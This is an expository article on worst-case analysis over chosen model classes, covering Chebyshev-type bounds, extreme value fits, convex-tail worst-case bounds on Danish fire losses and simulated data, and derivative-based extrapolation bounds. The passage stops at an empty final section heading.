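# Worst-case analysis over a chosen class of models as a guide to the risk of extrapolation

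## What a worst case is, and what it is relative to

Worst-case analysis over a model class is a method in statistics and decision theory for judging how bad things could be when the data don't determine the relevant probabilities. The analyst chooses a set of probability distributions that fit the observations, computes the quantity of interest (such as an expected loss or the probability of a disaster) under each one, and reports the worst value. Insurers, engineers and economists use the method mostly where a decision depends on events rarer or larger than those on record. The reported value is the worst only among the distributions the analyst chose to include.

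For example, McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, studied 2,156 Danish fire losses of more than one million kroner from 1980 to 1990. He wanted to price an insurance contract that pays the part of each loss between 50 and 200 million kroner, up to 150 million per loss. Only six of the losses were between 50 and 200 million, and one was larger, at 263 million.

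McNeil fitted several standard curves to these records and calculated the expected payout per loss under each, which ranged from 0.10 to 0.41 million kroner. Even within one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions that extreme value theory recommends for losses above a high threshold, the figure varied from 0.13 to 0.24 depending on the threshold. With the threshold at 10 million, it was 0.13. Deleting the largest fire lowered that to 0.09, and adding an imaginary fire of 350 million raised it to 0.19.

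Pricing the slice requires extrapolation, which is inference about a region of values or conditions with few or no observations. The support of a distribution is the set of values it can produce, and the observed support is the region the data cover. In the Danish records, the data are already sparse at 50 million. A model class is the set of distributions (or functions, if the unknown is a curve) that the analyst treats as possible. In decision problems, a class of distributions is also called an ambiguity set.

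Now write $a$ for an action, $X$ for the uncertain outcome, $L(a,X)$ for the loss and $\mathcal{P}$ for the model class. The restricted worst case of the action is its largest expected loss over the class:

$$W(a)=\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}E_P[L(a,X)].$$

When the quantity of interest is a probability, $L$ equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The symbol "sup", for supremum, stands for the least upper bound. A plain maximum will not always do, because sometimes no single member of the class reaches the bound although members come as close to it as one likes. A member that does reach it is the pessimistic distribution; other names for it are the worst-case and the least favourable distribution. The unrestricted worst case is the worst value over everything logically possible, which is usually just the largest loss that can occur. The minimax action is the one with the smallest restricted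 worst case:

$$a^*=\arg\min_{a}\,\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}E_P[L(a,X)].$$

The same rule is called maximin when it is stated in gains, where the aim is to make the smallest expected gain as large as possible.

For the Danish contract, the unrestricted worst case is 150 million kroner per loss, which would require every fire to cost 200 million or more and is useless for pricing. Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, restricted the worst case to distributions whose density is convex beyond about 29 million (it falls ever less steeply and has no bumps) and joins smoothly enough to the part that the data cover. Over this class they obtained an upper bound of 1.99 million on the expected payout, with 95% confidence. A generalised Pareto curve fitted to the same fire records gave them an interval from −0.03 to 0.23 million, though the negative end is an artefact because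 the payout cannot be negative. The worst-case bound is higher because it allows for more shapes of tail.

The choice of class can change the action as well as the bound. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, gives the example of a public facility that needs protection against natural disasters, with five levels of protection and five scenarios. The entries below are total costs, protection plus damage, in millions of dollars. The last column shows the worst cost if the analyst leaves scenario 5 off the list.

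| Protection | Scen. 1 | Scen. 2 | Scen. 3 | Scen. 4 | Scen. 5 | Worst of all five | Worst without scen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 8 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| Very high | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With all five scenarios in the class, the minimax choice is very high protection, at 12 million. Without scenario 5 it is high protection, with a worst case of 6 million. If scenario 5 then happens anyway, the bill is 13 million, more than double the figure that the analyst had called the worst case. (Each scenario here acts as a distribution with all its probability on one state. Adding mixtures of scenarios to the class would change nothing, because an average of costs cannot exceed the largest of them.)

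### Three standard deviations from the mean

A small example shows how much a bound depends on the class of models. Suppose an analyst knows a quantity's mean and standard deviation exactly and wants the probability that it falls three or more standard deviations from the mean. Let $Z$ be the quantity's signed distance from the mean in standard deviations, so $Z$ has mean 0 and variance 1.

Take first the class of all distributions with this mean and variance. Wherever $|Z|\ge 3$, the quantity $Z^2/9$ is at least 1, and everywhere else it is at least 0. Its expectation therefore cannot be smaller than the probability in question. That expectation is $1/9$, so the probability is at most 11.1%. This is the inequality of Bienaymé (1853) and Chebyshev (1867), which usually carries Chebyshev's name alone. As Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev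 and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, point out, equality holds only if $|Z|$ takes no values other than 0 and 3. The pessimistic distribution therefore has three points:

| Value of $Z$ | −3 | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/18 | 8/9 | 1/18 |

Its mean is 0 and its variance is $2\times 9/18=1$, as the data summary requires. Because the variance is fixed, the worst distribution places no probability between 0 and 3, where it would add variance without counting towards the event, and none beyond 3, where it would add more variance than necessary.

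Few real quantities look like that, and an analyst may be willing to assume that the density rises to a single peak and then falls. Vysočanskiĭ and Petunin (1982), in *On a Gauss inequality for the unimodal distributions*, proved that the probability of landing $k$ or more standard deviations from the mean is then at most $4/(9k^2)$ for every $k\ge 2$. At $k=3$ this is $4/81$, or 4.9%. Pukelsheim (1994), in *The Three Sigma Rule*, derives the result by elementary calculus and reads it as a justification for the old rule of thumb that three standard deviations leave out less than 5%.

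The factor $4/9$ is easy to find when the peak sits at the mean. Single-peaked distributions are mixtures of uniform ones, so try a distribution with probability $w$ spread evenly from $-c$ to $c$ and the remainder exactly at 0. Its variance is $wc^2/3$, which must equal 1, so $w=3/c^2$. The probability of landing at 3 or beyond, on either side, is

$$w\left(1-\frac{3}{c}\right)=\frac{3}{c^2}-\frac{9}{c^3},$$

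and this is largest at $c=4.5$, where it equals $4/81$. The pessimistic distribution thus has $23/27$ of its probability at the mean and spreads the other $4/27$ evenly out to 4.5 standard deviations on each side. Strictly speaking, a lump of probability at one point is not a density. Replacing it with a very narrow, very tall peak brings the probability as close to 4.9% as one likes, so here the bound is a supremum that no density attains. Gauss had proved the inequality for distances from the peak in the 1820s. Vysočanskiĭ and Petunin showed that it survives when the mean and the peak are in different places.

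If the analyst assumes a normal distribution, the class has one member and the probability is 0.27%. The table lists these figures and some others that follow from the inequalities in Ion and colleagues. The right-hand column gives the figures for values three or more standard deviations *above* the mean.

| Distributions in the class | Either side | Above only |
|---|---|---|
| All with the given mean and variance | 11.1% | 10.0% |
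| Symmetric | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Single-peaked | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Symmetric and single-peaked | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Normal | 0.27% | 0.135% |

The mean and standard deviation are the same in every row, yet the top figure for either side is about 41 times the bottom one. It is also hard to guess which assumptions will matter. Assuming symmetry nearly halves the bound for the upper side alone, but it doesn't change the either-side bound, because the three-point distribution is already symmetric. The worst-case distribution also depends on whether the bound is for one side or either side. For the upper side, over all distributions with the given mean and variance, it takes the value 3 with probability $1/10$ and $-1/3$ with probability $9/10$.

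Chebyshev's bound requires a known variance, which is a strong assumption in extrapolation. The variance depends heavily on the far tail, where there are no data, so an analyst who claims to know it has already restricted the tail a good deal. A generalised Pareto distribution, for example, has infinite variance once its shape parameter reaches one half. McNeil fitted many such distributions to the actual records of fire losses, at different thresholds, and tabulated the results for six of them. Five had a shape parameter of 0.60 or more, and the other came out at 0.50. If any of those five is right, the standard deviation is infinite and Chebyshev's inequality gives no bound.

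### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

These examples mix several kinds of ignorance, and decision theorists have names for them. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, distinguish three:

- Risk: the outcome is unknown but its probabilities are known. An insurer who knew the true distribution of fire losses would still not know next year's fires.
- Ambiguity: there are several candidate models, and the decision maker does not know what weight to give each. McNeil's curves, with their prices from 0.10 to 0.41, put the insurer in this position.
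- Misspecification: the models give flawed probabilities, in ways that the decision maker does not know. In the terms used here, the true process is not in the model class.

A restricted worst case is a way to handle ambiguity about which candidate distribution is true. It requires no weights on the candidates, and if the true distribution is one of them, the true expected loss cannot exceed the bound. If the class is misspecified, so that it omits the true distribution, the bound is no longer guaranteed, and the true expected loss can lie anywhere up to the unrestricted worst case. When the class has a single member, the worst case is the expected loss under that member, which is the case of pure risk.

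This could happen in manufacturing. Ion and colleagues studied their inequalities partly to bound the share of products that fall outside specification limits, and they regard a single peak as a very natural assumption in that setting. It surely often is, but if a machine nearly always cuts to the right length and occasionally slips by a fixed amount in one direction or the other, the lengths roughly follow the three-point distribution. An analyst who had assumed a single peak would then report a worst case of 4.9% when the true rate was near 11.1%, and couldn't detect the error from the mean and standard deviation.

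One could find clusters in a machine's output by measuring a few thousand pieces, but one can't do the same with fires, at least not soon. Lam and Mottet acknowledge that a convex tail rules out surprising bumps in the density. If fires in some type of factory tended to cost around 150 million kroner, there would be such a bump, and six observations between 50 and 200 million would hardly reveal it. They defend convexity on the grounds that all the common parametric distributions have convex tails. That is a good reason to think their class is wider than the usual practice of fitting one curve, but it is weaker evidence about Danish fires, since textbooks include those distributions largely because they are convenient.

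In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021) doubt that decision makers usually have the correct model among their hypotheses. They describe someone who applies maximin to a posited set of models as acting unconcerned about misspecification, even though it may well be present. They propose a criterion that also considers models outside the set, but penalizes them.

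### Wald, and Gilboa and Schmeidler

Sniedovich traces minimax calculations to Euler and Lambert, who in the eighteenth century looked for the solution whose largest error was as small as possible. Abraham Wald developed the idea into a theory of decision under uncertainty between 1939 and his 1950 book. In his theory, a statistician chooses a decision rule, which assigns an action to each possible set of data. Wald called the rule's expected loss under each candidate model its risk function. The minimax rule is the one whose risk function has the lowest maximum.

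Sniedovich stresses that the decision maker in this setting knows only that the true state is in the set under consideration, and has no information about which elements are more likely. Even this is a strong assumption. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues observe that those who set up decision problems in Wald's manner often assume that the correct model belongs to the posited set. This assumption makes the minimax value a guarantee about the actual expected loss.

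Gilboa and Schmeidler arrived at a similar formula in 1989 from another direction. Savage's theory of 1954 had represented a rational person's beliefs by a single probability distribution, and Ellsberg objected in 1961 that this seemed to leave no room for any uncertainty distinct from risk. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms on a person's preferences under which the person ranks an act $f$ by

$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C}\int u(f)\,dp,$$

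where $u$ is a utility function and $C$ is a set of probability distributions. The person then chooses the act with the highest $V$, which explains the usual name, maxmin expected utility. Here $C$ represents the person's beliefs, where Wald's set was a list of models of the world. The axioms establish that some such set exists for anyone who obeys them. They leave open which set it is, and they do not require the true distribution to be in it. If the truth does lie outside $C$, the expected utility that the chosen act really has can be lower than the minimum over $C$.

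## Bounding the probability of events more extreme than the data

Suppose an analyst has 200 observations, none of them between 4 and 5, and wants the probability that the next one falls in that interval. Lam and Mottet posed this problem with simulated data so that they could compare each answer with the truth. The observed frequency is zero, which is useless as an estimate of a small risk. A better answer requires an assumption about how the density continues beyond the observations.

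### The generalised Pareto fit

The usual assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of probability that deals with unusually large observations. McNeil compares its basic theorem, by Fisher and Tippett, to the central limit theorem. Sums of many independent draws tend towards a normal distribution. In a similar way the largest of many draws, suitably rescaled, can tend towards only one family of distributions, if it settles down at all. A companion theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan concerns the amounts by which observations overshoot a threshold $t$. For a wide class of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution once $t$ is high enough:

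$$P(X>t+y\mid X>t)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{s}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $s$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. When $\xi$ is positive, the tail falls like a power of $y$, and as $\xi$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-y/s}$. When $\xi$ is negative, the distribution ends at a finite point. The analyst estimates $s$ and $\xi$ from the observations above $t$, and the formula then gives the tail probability at every distance above $t$.

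It is hard to decide what threshold is "high enough". The theorem describes a limit as the threshold rises, and McNeil says that the theory gives no guidance on where to set the threshold. If it is too low, the excesses do not yet follow the formula and the fit is biased. If it is too high, few observations remain and the estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*, note that in a small data set there may be no threshold at which both errors are small.

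Lam and Mottet's 200 points illustrate this. They came from a lognormal distribution (the logarithms are normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5), which gives a value between 4 and 5 a probability of 0.00214. Lam and Mottet set the threshold for the Pareto fit at 1.8. About 12% of the lognormal distribution lies above that, or about 24 points in a sample of 200, so the usual large-sample formula gives $\xi$ a standard error of about 0.2. Errors of that size are common in either direction, and they change the estimated probability substantially. With $s$ held at 0.54, the ratio of tail probability to density at 1.8, the Pareto formula gives the interval from 4 to 5 a probability of 0.0017 if $\xi=0$ and 0.0037 if $\xi=0.2$. If $\xi=-0.2$, the distribution ends at 4.5 and the probability is only 0.00003.

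One remedy keeps the extreme value fit and considers every distribution within some distance of it. Lam and Mottet drop the formula altogether.

### Convex tails

Their method assumes only that the density is convex beyond the threshold. The analyst needs three numbers there: the height of the density, $\eta$; its slope, $-\nu$; and the probability of exceeding the threshold, $\beta$. Let $h(x)$ be the quantity of interest when the outcome is $x$, for example 1 if $x$ is between 4 and 5 and 0 otherwise. The worst case is then

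$$\sup_f\int_t^\infty h(x)f(x)\,dx$$

over all non-negative convex densities $f$ beyond $t$ that start at height $\eta$, fall no more steeply than $-\nu$, and enclose an area of $\beta$.

The tangent to the density at the threshold reaches zero at a distance $\eta/\nu$, and the triangle under it has area $\eta^2/(2\nu)$. A convex tail cannot fall below this line. If $\beta$ is smaller than the triangle's area, no convex tail fits the three numbers, and if the two are equal, only the line itself does. If $\beta$ is larger, the excess probability in the pessimistic tail lies wherever it does the most harm without breaking convexity.

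There are infinitely many convex tails to search, but each is an average of simple ramps. A ramp is a straight line that falls with slope $-\nu$ and reaches zero at some distance $Y$ beyond the threshold. If $Y$ is random, the average height of the ramps at distance $x$ is

$$f(t+x)=\nu\,E[\max(Y-x,0)].$$

Lam and Mottet prove, by integration by parts, that every admissible tail corresponds to exactly one distribution of $Y$. A ramp of length $Y$ has height $\nu Y$ at the threshold and area $\nu Y^2/2$, so matching $\eta$ and $\beta$ requires

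$$E[Y]=\frac{\eta}{\nu},\qquad E[Y^2]=\frac{2\beta}{\nu}.$$

The problem is now to find the distribution of $Y$, rather than the curve, that maximises $\nu E[H(Y)]$ for a given mean and second moment. Here $H(y)=\int_0^y (y-x)\,h(t+x)\,dx$ measures how much a ramp of length $y$ contributes. Chebyshev's problem is of the same kind, and its pessimistic distribution had three points.

Here too, it is enough to consider at most three values of $Y$. Their probabilities must satisfy three linear equations, which make them sum to 1 and give the right mean and second moment. With four or more values, one can shift probability among them while still satisfying all three equations. The target is also linear in the probabilities, so a shift in one direction or its opposite does not lower it, and one can continue until some value has no probability left. Each remaining value of $Y$ puts a kink in the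 density, so the search can be limited to tails with at most three straight pieces before they reach zero. If $h$ never rises again once it has fallen, as with a single interval or an insurance payout, Lam and Mottet show that two pieces suffice. In that case, with the three numbers known, one finds the bound by searching for the position of the first kink.

Sometimes an optimal tail exists, and sometimes the search only approaches the optimum. Lam and Mottet call the first case extremely light and the second extremely heavy. Both cases appear if the true tail is exponential with a mean excess of 1. Then $\eta=\nu=\beta$, so $E[Y]=1$ and $E[Y^2]=2$.

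- **Light.** Let the target be the interval from 2 to 3 units beyond the threshold. Their formula gives a tail that follows the tangent for 0.70 units, then bends to a gentler line that reaches zero at 4.30. It puts 15.1% of the tail probability in the interval, where the exponential puts 8.6%. No larger value than 4.30 is possible under this tail, since probability far beyond the interval would be wasted.
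- **Heavy.** Let the target be everything more than 2 units beyond the threshold. The tangent triangle takes up half of the tail probability and ends at 1. The other half can go into a long, almost flat strip. The longer the strip, the smaller the share of it that lies before 2, so the worst case approaches 50% of the tail probability although no tail attains it. The exponential value is 13.5%.

The heavy case also limits which questions the method can answer. If $h$ grows as any positive power of $x$, however small, the worst case is infinite whenever there is leftover probability that can be moved arbitrarily far into the tail. Convexity therefore gives no finite bound on the mean of an uncapped fire loss. The Danish contract has a finite bound because its payout is capped at 150 million kroner.

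### The two methods on the same data

An analyst has to estimate $\eta$, $\nu$ and $\beta$. Lam and Mottet used a kernel density estimate, which replaces each observation with a small smooth bump and adds the bumps up. They then resampled the data 1,000 times and used the spread of the results to set limits that should contain all three numbers at once with 95% confidence. The bound is the largest value over all convex tails whose three numbers fall within these limits. If the true tail is convex, the bound holds with at least the same confidence as the limits.

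The estimated density looked convex from about 1.5 onwards (the true lognormal is convex from 1.15). Lam and Mottet put their threshold much further out, at 3.1, which only two or three points in 200 would typically exceed. These are the results for the interval from 4 to 5:

| Method | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|
| Truth | 0.00214 |
| Generalised Pareto fit | 0.00111 |
| Worst case, with the three numbers known exactly | 0.00316 |
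| Worst case, with the three numbers estimated | 0.00880 |

The Pareto limit is about half the true value, and the worst-case bound is four times the true value. Most of the excess in the worst-case bound comes from estimating the three numbers. Using single best estimates instead of limits gave a worst case of 0.00204, slightly below the true value, so ignoring the estimation error would not have been safe.

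One sample could be unrepresentative, so Lam and Mottet drew 100 samples of 200 observations each and repeated both procedures for six intervals. The probabilities below are per million, and "covered" is the share of samples in which the limit was at least as high as the truth.

| Interval | Truth | Worst case, mean bound | Covered | Pareto, mean limit | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 2,140 | 10,300 | 94% | 3,870 | 62% |
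| 5–6 | 474 | 6,120 | 99% | 1,270 | 53% |
| 6–7 | 120 | 4,330 | 100% | 548 | 51% |
| 7–8 | 33.8 | 3,350 | 100% | 279 | 43% |
| 8–9 | 10.4 | 2,740 | 100% | 162 | 40% |
| 9–10 | 3.49 | 2,310 | 100% | 103 | 37% |

The Pareto limits exceed the true value on average but still fail in 38% to 63% of samples. A likely reason is that a sample with few large values makes the tail look short, which both lowers the estimate and narrows its interval. The comparison slightly favours the Pareto fit, because its figures are the upper ends of two-sided 95% intervals, and a one-sided 95% limit would be lower. The worst-case bound fails only in samples where the limits on the three numbers miss their true values.

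For the Danish fires, Lam and Mottet's bound of 1.99 million kroner on the expected payout is far above the Pareto fit's upper limit of 0.23 million. If each of the 15 fires above their threshold of 29 million had cost 200 million or more, the average payout over the 2,156 losses would have been 1.04 million. The bound is higher still, so the upper confidence limit on the chance of passing the threshold must have been at least 1.3%, compared with an observed share of 0.7%. An insurer could hardly sell the contract for 1.99 million. Lam and Mottet recommend the Pareto fit to someone who only wants the order of magnitude, and the worst-case bound to someone who needs a limit that holds with high probability.

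### How the bound loosens with distance

In the table of 100 repetitions, the mean worst-case bound is about 5 times the true probability for the interval from 4 to 5 and about 660 times the true probability for the interval from 9 to 10. The true probability falls by a factor of 600 between the two intervals, while the bound falls by a factor of less than 5.

For the probability of exceeding some level $b$, Bai and colleagues give a formula that shows the reason. With the three numbers known, and $b$ at least as far out as the point where the tangent reaches zero,

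$$\sup_f P(X>b)=\beta-\frac{\eta^2}{2\nu}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the level $b$. The bound stops falling past the end of the tangent because the long flat strip can carry the spare probability past any level. For an exponential tail with a mean excess of 1, the bound is half of $\beta$ at every distance of 1 or more. It is 1.4 times the true probability at a distance of 1, 10 times at 3 and 74 times at 5.

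The same fact makes some questions unanswerable. Suppose the threshold is at the 90th percentile of an exponential distribution, and an engineer wants the 99th percentile. Half of the top 10% of values can lie arbitrarily far out, so the worst-case 95th percentile is finite, but every higher one, including the 99th, is infinite.

Whether heavy tails make the bound looser depends on how one measures the distance from the threshold to the target. Bai and colleagues show that for the probability of exceeding twice the threshold, the bound is relatively tighter when the true tail is heavy, because the true probability is then larger. Lam and Mottet instead set the threshold at the 70th percentile and the target between the 98th and 99th. Their bound was about eight times the true value for a heavy Pareto tail and at most 2.1 times for a light gamma tail, because the top percentiles of a heavy-tailed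 distribution are far from its 70th.

A higher threshold shortens the distance to extrapolate and tightens the bound. When Lam and Mottet lowered theirs from 3.1 to 2.8, the mean bound on the probability of the interval from 4 to 5 rose from 0.0103 to 0.0131. But estimates of the density, and especially of its slope, get worse as the data thin out, and beyond 3.1 Lam and Mottet's confidence limits for the slope no longer contained the true value. The worst-case method thus also has a threshold problem, but a threshold set too low loosens the bound instead of introducing bias. The bound is still valid if the density is convex from the threshold on.

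Another way to tighten the bound is to use more information from the data above the threshold. Bai and colleagues require the tail to match averages computed from those data, within sampling error. They tested this on 200 samples of 500 points from each of three distributions, with the threshold at the 70th percentile. They bounded the probability of a value between the 99th and 99.5th percentiles, which is truly 0.005. The table gives the mean bound as a multiple of this true probability.

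| Assumption about the density beyond the threshold | Gamma | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 16.6 | 20.9 |
| It never rises | 5.4 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| It is convex | 3.1 | 4.0 | 6.8 |

The bounds covered the true value in at least 99.5% of samples, but the convex bound loosens with distance. For the gamma samples, it was 1.7 times the true probability when the target began at the 90th percentile and 3.1 times when it began at the 99th, although the true probability was 0.005 in both cases. With the extra averages, Bai and colleagues also obtained finite bounds on the 99th percentile. They warn that averages of powers of $X$ are not always appropriate constraints, because using them assumes the true averages are finite. This is a real restriction for an insurer, since most of McNeil's fits to the fire losses have infinite variance.

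Most of the tightening in the table comes from the second row, the assumption that the density never rises. Mottet and Lam (2017), in *On Optimization over Tail Distributions*, work out the bound for this weaker assumption by hand. If the analyst knows only $\beta$, the pessimistic density spreads it evenly from the threshold to the far end of the interval from $c$ to $d$, and the bound is

$$\beta\,\frac{d-c}{d-t}.$$

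For the lognormal with its threshold at 3.1, $\beta$ is 0.0118, so the bound on the interval from 4 to 5 is 0.0062. Assuming a convex tail density and using its exact height and slope at the threshold lowers the bound to 0.00316, which is Lam and Mottet's figure.

### A hump that the sample misses

All the test distributions so far have convex tails, so these experiments show how the methods perform when the shape assumption is true. It is easy to construct a case where it is false. Let 99% of the draws come from the same lognormal as before and 1% from a second source whose values all lie between 4 and 5. The density falls, rises again to a hump and then falls for good. The true probability of the interval is now

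$$0.01+0.99\times 0.00214=0.0121,$$

which is above the bound of 0.0088.

A sample of 200 contains nothing from the second source with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. The data are then 200 draws from the lognormal, and the analyst will compute the same kind of bound as Lam and Mottet, who got 0.0088 for their first sample and an average of 0.0103 over the 100 repetitions. Both values are too low, and no test on those 200 points could reveal the problem. The 95% confidence level does not protect against this, because it holds only if the tail is convex.

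Humps further out are more dangerous because the bound shrinks with distance, while the probability in the hump may not. If the second source supplies 0.5% of the draws, all between 9 and 10, a sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The average bound for that interval was 0.0023, less than half the true probability.

The sample also gives an upper limit without any assumption about shape. If an interval chosen in advance has probability 1.5%, 200 independent draws will all miss it only about 5% of the time. An empty interval therefore gives a 95% upper limit of 1.5%, wherever the interval is, and this limit does cover the 1.2% in the example. Assuming convexity lowers the limit to 0.88% for the interval from 4 to 5, and to about 0.23% for the interval from 9 to 10. The observations closer in help lower the limit only because we assume that the density keeps its shape where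 there are no observations.

Both papers suggest checking the shape by eye, Mottet and Lam from a plot of the estimated density or its derivative, and Bai and colleagues from the distribution around the threshold. Such a plot can show that the density is convex near 3, where there are still a few points, but it can't show anything about the shape at 4.5. The argument for convexity there has to come from knowledge of what produces the large values.

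A second source creates a hump only if it has a typical size of its own, somewhere beyond the threshold. The sum of two convex, falling curves is also convex and falling, so if small fires and large fires each have such a density beyond the threshold, the mixture has no hump there. Fires that destroy whole factories could create one, if the factories are of similar value. Similarly, rain may cause most floods on a river, in all sizes, while the failure of a particular dam would release roughly one reservoir's worth of water.

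McNeil assumes that the losses from the Danish fires are independent and of the same general type. The figures include damage to buildings and their contents as well as lost profits, so fires that close a large plant could conceivably form a group of their own. The data cannot settle this, but a claims adjuster or a fire engineer might know. If they think such a group exists, the insurer should estimate its frequency and cost separately and apply the convex bound only to the other fires.

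## Bounding a curve or a trend outside the observed range

Convexity limits how a density can continue past the data. In other problems the unknown is a curve, such as how a tree's foliage depends on its crown size, and the analyst wants its value beyond the observed range. A fitted line or polynomial gives an estimate, but little idea of how wrong it could be if the curve has a different shape there.

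In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) compute a range of possible values for the curve outside the observed support. They assume that the curve is no more extreme there than inside the support. For example, if its slope is between 0.5 and 2 throughout the observed support, they assume that it stays within those limits everywhere.

### The assumption and the bounds

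Let $f$ be the curve, $\mathcal{D}$ the observed support and $\mathcal{X}$ the wider range of interest. The analyst chooses an order $q$, where order 1 refers to the slope and order 2 to the second derivative, and assumes that the $q$-th derivative stays within its observed limits:

$$\ell_q\le f^{(q)}(x)\le u_q\ \text{ for all } x\in\mathcal{X},\qquad \ell_q=\inf_{z\in\mathcal{D}}f^{(q)}(z),\quad u_q=\sup_{z\in\mathcal{D}}f^{(q)}(z).$$

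If the curve depends on several inputs, the derivative must stay within its limits in every direction.

Taylor's theorem turns this into bounds on $f$ itself. Starting from any observed point $x_0$, one can write $f(x)$ as a polynomial in the distance $x-x_0$, using the derivatives at $x_0$ up to order $q-1$, plus a remainder. The remainder contains the $q$-th derivative at some unknown point between $x_0$ and $x$. Only this term can depend on the unobserved part of the curve, so Pfister and Bühlmann replace the derivative in it with its most extreme observed values. For $x$ to the right of $x_0$, the upper bound is

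$$f(x)\le\sum_{k=0}^{q-1}f^{(k)}(x_0)\frac{(x-x_0)^k}{k!}+u_q\frac{(x-x_0)^q}{q!},$$

and the lower bound has $\ell_q$ in place of $u_q$. Every observed $x_0$ gives a valid pair of bounds, so the method keeps the smallest upper bound and the largest lower bound. For a curve with one input, orders 1 and 2 give the tightest bounds beyond the data when $x_0$ is at the edge. Inside the observed support both bounds equal $f$, so the method changes nothing where there are data.

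Pfister and Bühlmann prove that every curve that agrees with $f$ on the observed support and obeys the derivative limits lies between the bounds. They also prove a partial converse. If $\mathcal{X}$ is closed and bounded, some curves that obey the limits come arbitrarily close to the upper bound over the whole of $\mathcal{X}$, and others to the lower bound. The bounds are therefore the restricted worst cases in the two directions, and tightening them would require further assumptions.

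If a single prediction is needed, the midpoint of the two bounds is the minimax choice. Pfister and Bühlmann show that it minimises the worst-case mean squared error over all curves in the class.

### Two assumptions that contradict each other

The analyst still has to choose the order, and this choice can matter more than the width of the bounds. Suppose that a curve observed from 0 to 10 ends at a height of 20 with a slope of 2. Its slope has run from 0.5 to 2, and its second derivative has stayed between 0.05 and 0.25. At 15, five units past the edge, the first-order bounds are

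$$20+0.5\times 5=22.5\quad\text{and}\quad 20+2\times 5=30.$$

The second-order bounds start from the final slope and add the curvature:

$$20+2\times5+0.05\times\tfrac{5^2}{2}=30.6\quad\text{and}\quad 20+2\times5+0.25\times\tfrac{5^2}{2}=33.1.$$

The intervals do not overlap, although both rest on the same data and each assumption sounds modest. They don't overlap at any other distance either:

| Assumption | At 12 | At 15 | At 25 |
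|---|---|---|---|
| Slope stays between 0.5 and 2 | 21.0 to 24.0 | 22.5 to 30.0 | 27.5 to 50.0 |
| Second derivative stays between 0.05 and 0.25 | 24.1 to 24.5 | 30.6 to 33.1 | 55.6 to 78.1 |

The slope reaches its highest observed value, 2, at the edge of the observed range and is still rising there. The second-order assumption requires it to keep rising by at least 0.05 per unit, but the first-order assumption doesn't allow it to exceed 2. No curve can satisfy both assumptions beyond the edge, because any further rise would take the slope above 2.

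In this example the data are evidence against the first-order assumption, because the slope could stop rising at 10 only if the second derivative changed abruptly there. The second-order assumption could still be wrong, since many quantities grow faster and faster and then level off. If the slope peaked at 2.16 soon after 10 and fell to 0.75 by 15, the curve could reach 29.0, well below the second-order interval. That curve would break both assumptions, but the first-order interval would still contain the value it reached.

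Moving to a higher order does not solve this problem. Suppose the second derivative rose steadily from 0.05 to 0.25 over the observed range. The third derivative is then constant at 0.02, and the third-order bounds at 15 coincide at 33.5, above the whole second-order interval. If the second derivative instead fell steadily from 0.25 to 0.05, every number in the original description would be the same, but the third-order bounds would coincide at 30.2. The intervals at 15 get narrower as the order rises because each order assumes that a finer feature of the curve persists, so a narrower interval is not evidence that the feature does persist.

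### Simulated and real data

In practice the analyst must estimate the curve and its derivatives from noisy observations. The curve is usually the average or a quantile of the outcome at each value of the inputs. Pfister and Bühlmann start from the fitted values of any regression method, estimate the derivatives by fitting low-degree polynomials to nearby points, and insert the results into the bounds. With more than one input they use only first-order bounds, because higher orders would take too much computation.

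The procedure was tested on piecewise linear curves with a stretch of each input's range missing and slopes chosen so that the first-order assumption held. As the sample grew from 100 to 1,600 points, the estimated bounds approached the correct ones when the starting method was a random forest, a support vector machine or a neural network, but not when it was linear regression, which cannot fit such a curve even within the data. The ordinary predictions in the missing regions depended on the method, but the midpoints of the bounds largely agreed across methods.

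In 22 of the 50 data sets with 1,600 points and two inputs, the correct bounds nearly coincided even in the missing region. This can happen in a gap with data on both sides. If the curve climbs across the gap by exactly the steepest observed slope times the gap's width, it must be a straight line there. The distance to the nearest observation is therefore a poor measure of how risky an extrapolation is. Pfister and Bühlmann propose scoring the risk by dividing the distance between the bounds by the typical size of the noise. When they ranked points by this score, they could keep about 75% of them before the prediction error rose sharply, compared with 50% when they ranked by distance to the nearest observation.

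These simulations could not test the assumption because they were built to satisfy it. Pfister and Bühlmann tested it partially on two real data sets, predicting the dry mass of a tree's foliage from its crown area in one and the age of abalone, a shellfish, from its measurements in the other. They sorted each data set by size (crown area or shell length), cut it into eight slices, and predicted each slice from the other seven. Four standard methods of making 80% prediction intervals worked well on random splits but covered too few outcomes in some of these slices. Widening the intervals with the extrapolation bounds removed the shortfall, although it made some intervals wider than necessary.

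Pfister and Bühlmann take this as evidence that the assumption holds in both data sets, but they grant that any guarantee for extrapolation must rest on a condition nobody can check. The evidence is weaker than it may look, because six of the eight slices had data on both sides. Only the smallest and largest trees and shells tested predictions past the end of the range. Even their outcomes had been recorded, so the test can't show how trees larger than any in the data behave.

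### Trends after a policy change

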